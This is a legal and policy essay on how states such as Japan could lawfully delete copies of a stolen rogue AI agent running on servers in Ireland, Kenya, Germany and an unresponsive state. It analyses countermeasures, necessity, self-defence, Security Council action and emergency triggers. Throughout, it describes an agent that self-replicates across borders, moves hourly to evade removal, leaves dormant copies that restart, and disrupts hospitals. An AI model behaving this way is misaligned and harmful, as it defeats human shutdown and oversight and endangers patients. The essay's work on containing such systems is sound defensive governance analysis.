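The comparison with disasters is helpful because a flood, like a rogue AI agent, has no intent. But the argument for extending a state's duties to people in other countries is weaker than the article suggests. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear climate change claims by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries, because the claimants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. Patients in Osaka would have the same difficulty with a claim against a European host state.

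### How a countermeasure works

Suppose a copy of the agent is attacking Japanese hospitals from a rented server abroad, and the host state has not answered. Japan could delete that copy as a countermeasure only if it met conditions that come mainly from the 2001 articles on state responsibility.

A victim state may take countermeasures only after the host state has failed in its duty. Japan therefore could not use them against a copy that had only just arrived and that the host state did not yet know about. It also could not use them if the host state was doing what it reasonably could.

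**Attribution** is simple when Japan relies on the host state's duty of due diligence. Police and ministries are organs of that state, so their failure to act is attributed to it. Japan does not have to prove who released the agent.

Before taking countermeasures, Japan must call on the host state to comply with its obligations. It must also normally announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. In an urgent case it may skip the announcement and the offer, but it must still make the initial demand. This exception helps against an agent that could read about the plan or move before talks began.

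The victim state's response must be proportionate to the injury. Deleting one copy of the agent to protect several hospitals would easily meet this requirement, but taking down a hosting company with 5,000 customers to stop a minor nuisance would not.

As far as possible, Japan must choose a measure that lets it resume performing its obligations. It must stop once the host state complies, and it may not use force at any stage.

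The hardest question is whether deleting the agent has the right purpose, since a countermeasure must be meant to make the host state comply with its obligations. Schmitt thinks the victim may direct a countermeasure against the hackers if their host state is in breach. Corn doubts that disabling criminals' equipment puts any pressure on the host government. His objection is stronger for an agent than for a criminal gang, because a government that shelters a gang may value it, as Russia perhaps did, but few governments would mind losing a rogue agent they had not tried to investigate.

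The Corfu Channel case also gives Corn some support. The judgment gave victims a right to complain about a negligent host state, but the Court still condemned Britain's later minesweeping as a breach of Albania's sovereignty. It treated Albania's plain failure in its duty only as an extenuating circumstance, which did not entitle Britain to do Albania's work itself. The precedent is not conclusive, because Britain sent a large naval force and did not rely on the modern law of countermeasures.

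Japan could avoid the problem by pressuring the government directly, for example by suspending landing rights under an aviation treaty. That would clearly be a countermeasure, but the agent would keep running until the government gave in.

Against REvil, the United States could have met several of these conditions. It had warned Russia twice and waited three months, and blocking a website is easy to reverse. But there was no accepted duty for Russia to have broken, largely because of the United States' own position on due diligence.

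The procedure is much harder to follow when the agent moves. If it copies itself from an unresponsive state to a neighbour, the neighbour has broken no duty. Japan has to notify that government and give it a fair chance to act, and by then the agent may have moved again. A victim state also cannot take countermeasures against a country that wants to help but has no capable cyber police, because that country is not in breach, however much harm the agent does from there.

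Many victim states would need someone else to carry out the operation. Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, counts eleven states that have said whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures. Only six clearly support allowing this in some form: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland. Supporters argue that without such help, only states with skilled hackers can enforce their rights. That is a fair point, but six states are far too few to settle customary law.

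### Whether deletion is reversible

Under the 2001 articles, a measure has to be reversible mainly in the legal sense, meaning that the state taking it can resume the duty it set aside. Japan could set aside its duty to respect the host state's sovereignty, delete the agent, leave the server and then resume that duty. On this reading, deletion can qualify as reversible even if the files cannot be recovered.

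On a stricter reading, the host state must be able to get back what it lost. Japanese officials could prepare for this by pausing the virtual machine, encrypting the weights where they are and keeping the key, or taking an encrypted copy before deleting the original. But a paused agent can start again if the hosting company restarts the machine, and any saved copy of the weights could be stolen.

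The articles require reversibility only "as far as possible", so Japan need not leave a dangerous agent in working order. The host state's strongest complaint would probably concern the loss of evidence and other people's files. Its police may want the agent's logs to find out who rented the server, and a customer may have kept the only copy of her accounts on the same disk. Japanese officials have a good case that the deletion is reversible enough if they save the logs and files and remove only the agent, but not if they wipe the whole disk because it is quicker.

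### Self-defence and the armed-attack threshold

The UN Charter generally forbids states to use force against each other, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Whether an attack counts as an armed attack depends on its scale and effects. A cyberattack that kills or seriously injures a number of people would qualify on most views (Terranova, *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*), though most rogue agents would do much less harm.

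The hospital attack in CCDCOE's scenario illustrates how high the threshold for an armed attack is. Doctors lose access to records and scans, operations are delayed, and several patients suffer injuries that prompt treatment would have prevented, but nobody dies. CCDCOE thinks this is unlikely to amount even to a use of force, let alone an armed attack, partly because the harm is indirect and no military is involved. The answer would probably be different if an agent switched off life-support machines across a country and hundreds of patients died.

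Even then, it is doubtful that an agent acting for nobody can commit an armed attack. Marques thinks international law is moving away from intention towards effects and foreseeability, but he is writing about systems that states deploy. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, however, the International Court of Justice considered whether the attacker had aimed at American ships in particular. A very large accident may justify an emergency response without being an armed attack under the UN Charter.

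States also disagree about whether a state may use force in self-defence against a private group in a country that has not itself attacked anyone. The United States and some others accept this if the host state is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the group. Terranova finds versions of this argument in Israel's operations in Lebanon, Turkey's in Iraq and the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts accepted the argument for cyberattacks, but France expressly rejects it and says that a failure of due diligence can never justify force.

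Terranova wants to drop "unable" from the "unwilling or unable" test. She fears that poor countries, which are least able to stop AI-enabled attacks from their territory, would otherwise become the easiest targets for foreign intervention. Her proposal would restrict victim states less than it seems to, because a government that cannot remove an agent can invite someone who can. If it refuses to act or accept help, it starts to look unwilling.

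Self-defence would matter if a state wanted to bomb the data centre, but it adds little when the state only wants to delete files, since a careful deletion is very unlikely to be a use of force. Any force would still have to be necessary and proportionate. Destroying a building to stop one copy of the agent is neither if other copies survive elsewhere or if cutting off the electricity would work just as well.

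### RAND's three extreme measures

Deleting copies one at a time may be hopeless when they are running all over the world. In November 2025 Vermeer, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, examined three measures that the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice against a globally distributed rogue AI: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none offered a reliable solution and all risked severe collateral damage.

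#### A nuclear explosion in space

A high-altitude nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a vast area. 112.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reports that an American test 250 miles above the Pacific in 1962 put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 900 miles away. Reaching computers worldwide would take many such explosions, and another nuclear power might mistake them for the start of a war and retaliate.

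The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in space. The United States maintains that the treaty does not cover the use of nuclear weapons in war, but a rogue agent that no state controls is hard to describe as an enemy in a war. The explosion would probably also be a use of force against every country whose power grids and hospitals it disabled. Self-defence would not excuse it, because most of those countries would have attacked nobody and many would be trying to help. Necessity would not excuse it either, because it does not allow one state to sacrifice the essential interests of others. The only secure legal basis would be the consent of every affected state, which would be almost impossible to get at short notice.

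#### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer considered interfering with the gateway protocols that pass traffic between networks. The internet has so many cables and alternative routes that a complete shutdown may be practically impossible. A partial shutdown could leave the agent's copies running on their own machines while ambulances and banks lost their internet connections.

A state may cut its own networks off from the rest of the world. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, allows a member to suspend international services if it immediately informs the other members. Human rights law still limits how long and how widely a state may do this.

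Nearly every state that treats sovereignty as a rule would consider it a breach to disconnect other countries from the internet, because the loss of function would be so large. The victim state could not justify the disconnection as a countermeasure, since countermeasures may not violate the rights of states that have done nothing wrong. A plea of necessity would be especially awkward, because the Netherlands gives an attack that makes almost the whole internet inaccessible as an example of the peril that *justifies* the plea.

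#### AI tools that hunt the agent

Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* describes one version of Vermeer's last option as "digital vermin", self-modifying programs that would spread through computers and compete with the rogue AI. They might do less damage than a nuclear pulse, but they might also get out of control and become a second rogue system.

Each time such a program entered a computer abroad, it would raise the same questions as a police officer deleting the agent by hand, but in nearly every country at once. Attribution would also be easy, because the United States would be responsible for a program that its own military released, even if nobody is responsible for the rogue agent. That responsibility would include foreseeable damage, such as damage to a hospital in a country that had never hosted the agent.

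This is the only one of the three measures that a state could plausibly limit to countries that consent. The tool would have to stay reliably on approved networks and stop on command, so it would need to be more like the PlugX delete command than like vermin. The more freely a tool can adapt and spread, the harder it is to keep within consenting states.

### What the Security Council could authorise

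The UN Security Council could remove many of these legal obstacles with one resolution. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it must first find a threat to the peace, but it doesn't have to identify who is responsible. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, though no government had caused it.

If the UN Security Council found a threat to the peace, it could order every host state to disconnect the agent. The order would bind even governments that deny any general duty of due diligence. Article 41 of the UN Charter allows measures short of force, including the interruption of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". The Council could also authorise named states to enter servers and delete copies without the host's consent. If these measures were not enough, Article 42 would let it authorise force. The Council would not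 need a prior breach or an armed attack to take any of these steps.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). A permanent member may veto a Chapter VII resolution even if the agent is running on its territory. *Governing AI Agents Globally* calls the Council "often paralyzed" by geopolitical divisions. China or Russia might refuse to let American officials into their data centres, and the United States might block a resolution that opened its cloud companies to foreign investigators.

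The Security Council can move quickly when its members agree. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened, in August 1990. But a general condemnation is easier to draft than a resolution permitting states to break into computers. A list of servers could be out of date within an hour, so a useful resolution would have to cover the agent wherever it runs. Russia and China have reason to distrust such broad wording. In 2011 they abstained on a resolution that authorised the protection of civilians in Libya, and later complained that NATO had used it to overthrow the government.

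## The cases applied to one agent in six countries

In the hypothetical case from the first section, someone stole an agent's weights from an American developer, and copies that nobody controls are disrupting hospital computers in Japan. The copies run on an American cloud company's servers in Ireland, on local hosting companies' servers in Kenya and in a state that does not answer requests, and on hijacked private computers in Germany.

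### What each of the six states may do

The United States can apply its criminal law to the theft, which happened at a company on its territory. It has a weaker claim over the attack, unless an American released the agent. American police can search the developer's offices, but there are no copies of the agent in the United States for them to delete. With a CLOUD Act warrant, they can get the agent's files and logs from the cloud company's Irish servers, but an American order to shut those servers down would be more doubtful. If American soldiers deleted the Kenyan copy, the United States could repeat its view that such operations are not automatically unlawful. It would struggle to plead necessity, which protects a state's own essential interests, because no American hospital is under attack.

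Ireland can apply its criminal law to what happens on the servers in Dublin, seize them, or order the company's local business to disconnect them. It does not need American agreement, even though the parent company is American. Kenya has the same powers over its own hosting company, and they matter more there because foreign courts have little power over that company. The positions Ireland and the African Union have taken on sovereignty would make it awkward for Ireland or Kenya to access machines abroad remotely.

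Germany probably has the most machines that need copies of the agent removed. Once its new law is in force, its federal police can delete the copies directly, usually with a court order or the owner's permission. The law gives Germany no right against the other host states.

The unresponsive state has all the powers of a host state whether or not it uses them, and its failure to respond does not transfer them to Japan.

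Japan can apply its criminal law because the damaged computers are on its territory. It can also block the agent's traffic there and help the hospitals restore their data. If the cloud company has an office in Japan, Japan could try to order the company to act, much as Canadian courts did with Google, but it has no such leverage over a Kenyan firm that does no business in Japan.

| State | Apply its criminal law | Act on its own soil | Order a company to act | Delete a copy abroad without consent |
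|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, to the theft | Yes, but no copies are there | For data in Ireland, yes; for a shutdown there, disputed | Disputed* |
| Ireland | Yes | Yes | Yes, for servers in Ireland | Disputed* |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes, the local host | Disputed*; no on the African Union's view |
| Germany | Yes | Yes, usually with a court order for private computers | Yes, internet providers and hosts in Germany | Disputed* |
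| Unresponsive state | Yes | Yes, but it does not | Yes, but it does not | Disputed* |
| Japan | Yes, to the attack | Yes, but no copies are there | Perhaps, through offices in Japan | Disputed*; necessity may excuse it |

\* The answer changes with the position taken on the sovereignty threshold.

The starred answers concern a careful deletion meant only to stop the harm. On the African Union's view, all of them become "no". On the Canadian view, they probably become "yes" if nothing else on the machine stops working. Entering the machine to collect evidence for a trial would be harder to defend.

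### The order of steps for Japan

Japan would start by asking the companies. The hospitals or Japan's computer emergency team could send the requests, since some governments object when foreign police approach people on their soil. This step would probably stop the Irish copies, because the cloud company can suspend the accounts under its own terms. The Kenyan company might do the same if it trusts a request from a hospital it doesn't know. Japan should also write to the hosting company in the unresponsive state. That company might reply even though its government does not, and Japan could hardly claim that deletion was the only way if it had never asked.

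The next step is an urgent call to the contact points that the Budapest Convention requires. Their main job is to preserve and trace data, so the call would probably stop few copies of the agent, but it might help locate others.

Most of the German copies would be removed at the third step, host-state consent. Germany could remove them itself or approve a clean-up on named networks, as countries did for PlugX. Some copies would survive on computers that were switched off or seemed to be in another country. If 10,000 German computers were infected and the clean-up reached 95% of them, 500 would still be infected. At this step, Kenya could also order its hosting company to act if the company had ignored Japan's request.

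Japan would need the fourth step, an order from the home state, only if the cloud company refused to help and Ireland did nothing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill still before Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large AI provider to shut down its system after a loss of control. Ignoring the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. A Democrat and a Republican introduced the bill on 23 July, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

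The bill would probably not reach the Irish copies anyway. It covers companies that operate an AI system, offer it to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The developer does not operate the copies in Dublin, and the cloud company only rents out the machines. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) also points out that none of the bill's measures covers servers or their power supply. The United States might help more by asking the developer for digital fingerprints of the stolen files. Hosting companies could search for these fingerprints, but they would not match a copy that the agent had compressed.

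After these four steps, the copy in the unresponsive state and the last copies in Germany remain. Germany is cooperating, so Japan has no good reason to enter German machines on its own. Japan could argue that carefully deleting the copy in the unresponsive state does not breach that state's sovereignty, and rely on necessity or countermeasures in case it does.

The earlier steps would strengthen both of those grounds. They show that the host state knew about the server and did nothing, which Japan must prove to take countermeasures for a failure of due diligence. They also make the deletion more useful, because removing the last copy might protect the hospitals. But the hospitals may be able to block a single copy at a known address easily, and then deleting it is no longer the only way to protect them.

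### If the copies move every hour or patients may die today

Two changes to the facts affect most of these steps:

| Step or legal ground | If the copies move every hour | If patients may die within the day |
|---|---|---|
| Company request | Works if the company itself looks for new copies | More companies will act at once |
| Treaty contact | Helps to trace the agent but not to stop it | Gets quicker attention, but creates no duty to switch a server off |
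| Host-state consent | Useful only if given beforehand for whole networks | Japan can wait hours for an answer, not days |
| Home-state order | Could cover one company's servers in many countries, with the same legal doubts | The host state is less likely to object |
| Necessity | The danger is more urgent, but deleting one copy may achieve nothing | The peril is grave and imminent if that copy is causing it |
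| Countermeasures | Not available against a new host that has broken no duty | Japan may skip the offer to negotiate, but must still demand that the host state act |

If the copies move, the biggest problem is that government permission comes too late. Even if every government answered in six hours, which would be remarkably fast, a copy that moves every hour would have left the server at least five hours before permission arrived. Large cloud companies become more important because they can look for the same behaviour in all their data centres at once. The answers on criminal law hardly change, except that every new host state gains a claim to territorial jurisdiction.

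If lives are at risk that day, Japan would take the first four steps at the same time. It could plead necessity after a few unanswered calls. On the African Union's view, entering the server would still be a breach, but necessity could excuse it. A claim of self-defence would remain doubtful.

The hardest case for Japan combines the two changes. Japan would have to enter computers in a state that had known about the agent for perhaps ten minutes. It could not take countermeasures against that state, and it could plead necessity only if deleting that copy would protect the patients before the agent moved again. Japan should at least call the host state while Japanese officers are logging in, so that the state can take over or object.

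### Who acted, with whose consent, and on what ground

The operations in the earlier cases differ widely on four points. The table excludes Japan's and Germany's new laws because they create powers and are not operations.

| Case | Who acted | Whose consent they sought | What they changed on the machines | Legal ground stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent break-ins, 2026 | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Nobody's; the systems were their own | Closed flaws and stopped the agents | None needed |
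| Chelyabinsk, 2000 | FBI | None; the prosecutor said Russia had ignored requests for help | Nothing deleted; copied files | An American warrant, obtained after the copying |
| Playpen, 2015 | FBI | Nobody's is known, though some foreign police seem to have taken part | Ran code that reported each computer's address | One warrant from Virginia |
| Emotet, 2021 | German police and partners | The states with command servers, but apparently not most victims' states | Replaced the malware's keys and server list, then uninstalled it | German evidence-gathering powers |
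| PlugX, 2024 | France and other participating states | Each participating state's | Mostly sent the malware's own delete command | National approvals and American warrants |
| Microsoft Ireland, 2013–2018 | American prosecutors, through Microsoft | Not Ireland's | Nothing; they wanted copies of emails | An American statute |
| Export-control order, 2026 | US Commerce Department, through Anthropic | No other state's | Access to two models ended worldwide | American export controls |
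| Glowing Symphony, 2016 | American military | About 15 states notified; no known consent | Deleted files and locked users out | None published in international law |
| Trickbot, 2020 | U.S. Cyber Command, according to officials | Nobody's is known | Changed the server address that the malware called | None published |
| REvil, 2021 | An allied agency and U.S. Cyber Command | None known; the United States asked Russia to act | Copied keys and put up a duplicate site | None published |

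Almost every legal ground in the table comes from domestic law. When states changed machines abroad without the host state's known consent, they did not publicly explain why international law allowed it. Japan's government has gone further by telling parliament that necessity may excuse such operations.

In the botnet cases, police usually asked other states about servers but not about victims' computers, with PlugX as the main exception. This pattern does not help Japan, because the copy in the unresponsive state is on a rented server.

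The Chelyabinsk search is the closest match for that copy, because the FBI knew the machines were in Russia and said the Russian government had not replied. Russia opened a criminal case over the search. Operation Glowing Symphony is closer to what Japan would do on the server, but the United States was at war with Islamic State, and Japan could not claim to be at war with an agent that acts for nobody.

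### Deciding when an emergency begins

A faster procedure needs a rule for when to start it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. It recommends escalation procedures, regular exercises and more coordination between countries.

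*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets the earliest trigger. It calls for international coordination as soon as a copy of the weights leaves the developer's control or the developer loses control of the system, even if nobody has been harmed. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which even a single case of smallpox must be reported. In the six-country case, the trigger would be met when the developer discovered the theft, perhaps days before the first hospital lost its computers.

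By contrast, Gomez and colleagues note that California's law on frontier models counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. The European Union's AI Act also generally requires harm before an incident counts. An early trigger will produce some false alarms, but preparing a list of contacts and networks does little damage if the agent never appears.

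*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) offers a scale from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, where controls have failed and attempts to correct the system do not work. Measurable harm appears at level 4. The scale is meant for tracking the general risk and would probably come too late as a trigger for deleting copies.

### Consent agreed in advance

The most developed plan for agreeing on rules early comes from Chatham House, a London policy institute. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) propose that governments draft "off-the-shelf" treaties they can adopt quickly in a crisis. Their model is an amendment on refrigerant gases that American negotiators drafted years before states agreed to it in 2016. They also suggest that the United Nations office for digital technology write procedures for cross-border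 AI incidents without waiting for a treaty.

Wilkinson and colleagues would let states start drafting the treaty but put off the hardest question, what limits to place on sovereignty, until the treaty is ready to take effect. This makes it easier to begin, but that question is most of what a treaty on rogue agents has to settle. A draft that does not state who may enter whose servers would save Japan little time.

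The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere, propose something closer to a standing arrangement. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* calls for emergency preparedness agreements under which national AI safety authorities would commit to incident reporting, warning thresholds and contingency plans. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also call for broad emergency plans that governments can easily put into effect.

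*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out graded measures that range from isolating one system to shutdowns in several countries at once. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that dealing with an agent established worldwide will take either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty", but he does not address the politics. He also warns that an agent may leave dormant copies that restart once the emergency measures end. Consent for a single deletion would therefore be too narrow, and three-month permissions like those in the PlugX clean-up would be more suitable.

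States have already given advance consent by treaty in other fields. Under the 1990 Schengen convention, European police chasing a suspect caught in the act of certain offences may cross a land border if there is no time to ask for permission first. They must contact the other country's authorities by the time they cross, and stop if told to. A 2004 agreement between the United States and Liberia covers ships on the high seas suspected of carrying materials for weapons of mass destruction. If Liberia acknowledges an American request to board one of its ships and then does not answer within two hours, the Americans may board.

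A two-hour rule for servers would solve the problem of slow replies. Governments would probably agree to it less readily than Liberia did, because a server is on their own soil and may hold other people's files. The rule also wouldn't bind a state that refuses to sign, and an agent could look for servers in those states.

### Laws and channels that states have adopted

No government is publicly known to have agreed in advance to let another delete a rogue agent from machines on its territory. Even domestic powers to stop a running AI system are rare. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop something. Three of those, in the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, cover a system in operation. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to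 people, but Perez doubts that a power spread so widely would work in a real emergency.

He wants emergency authority to order a stop at the infrastructure level, which none of the forty in his survey covers. Germany's new law partly fills that gap, but it is a cybersecurity law and so outside his survey.

Legal authority may not be enough. Perez also studied 1,213 reported AI incidents. Among those involving autonomous systems where a stop was possible but absent, the technical means was missing in 30 cases and the legal authority in only five. Most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about an agent on a server. They are still a reason to test the tools for finding and deleting copies before anyone needs permission to use them.

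The main step between governments so far is a communication channel for AI incidents, which the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). They also planned further talks on advanced AI by November. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), the summit that month ended without a formal AI agreement. On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, also called for crisis hotlines and incident reporting with China (Lin, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*, 2026).

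If a copy of the agent were found in Shanghai, an American official could use the new channel to report it within minutes, but China would still decide whether to switch the server off.
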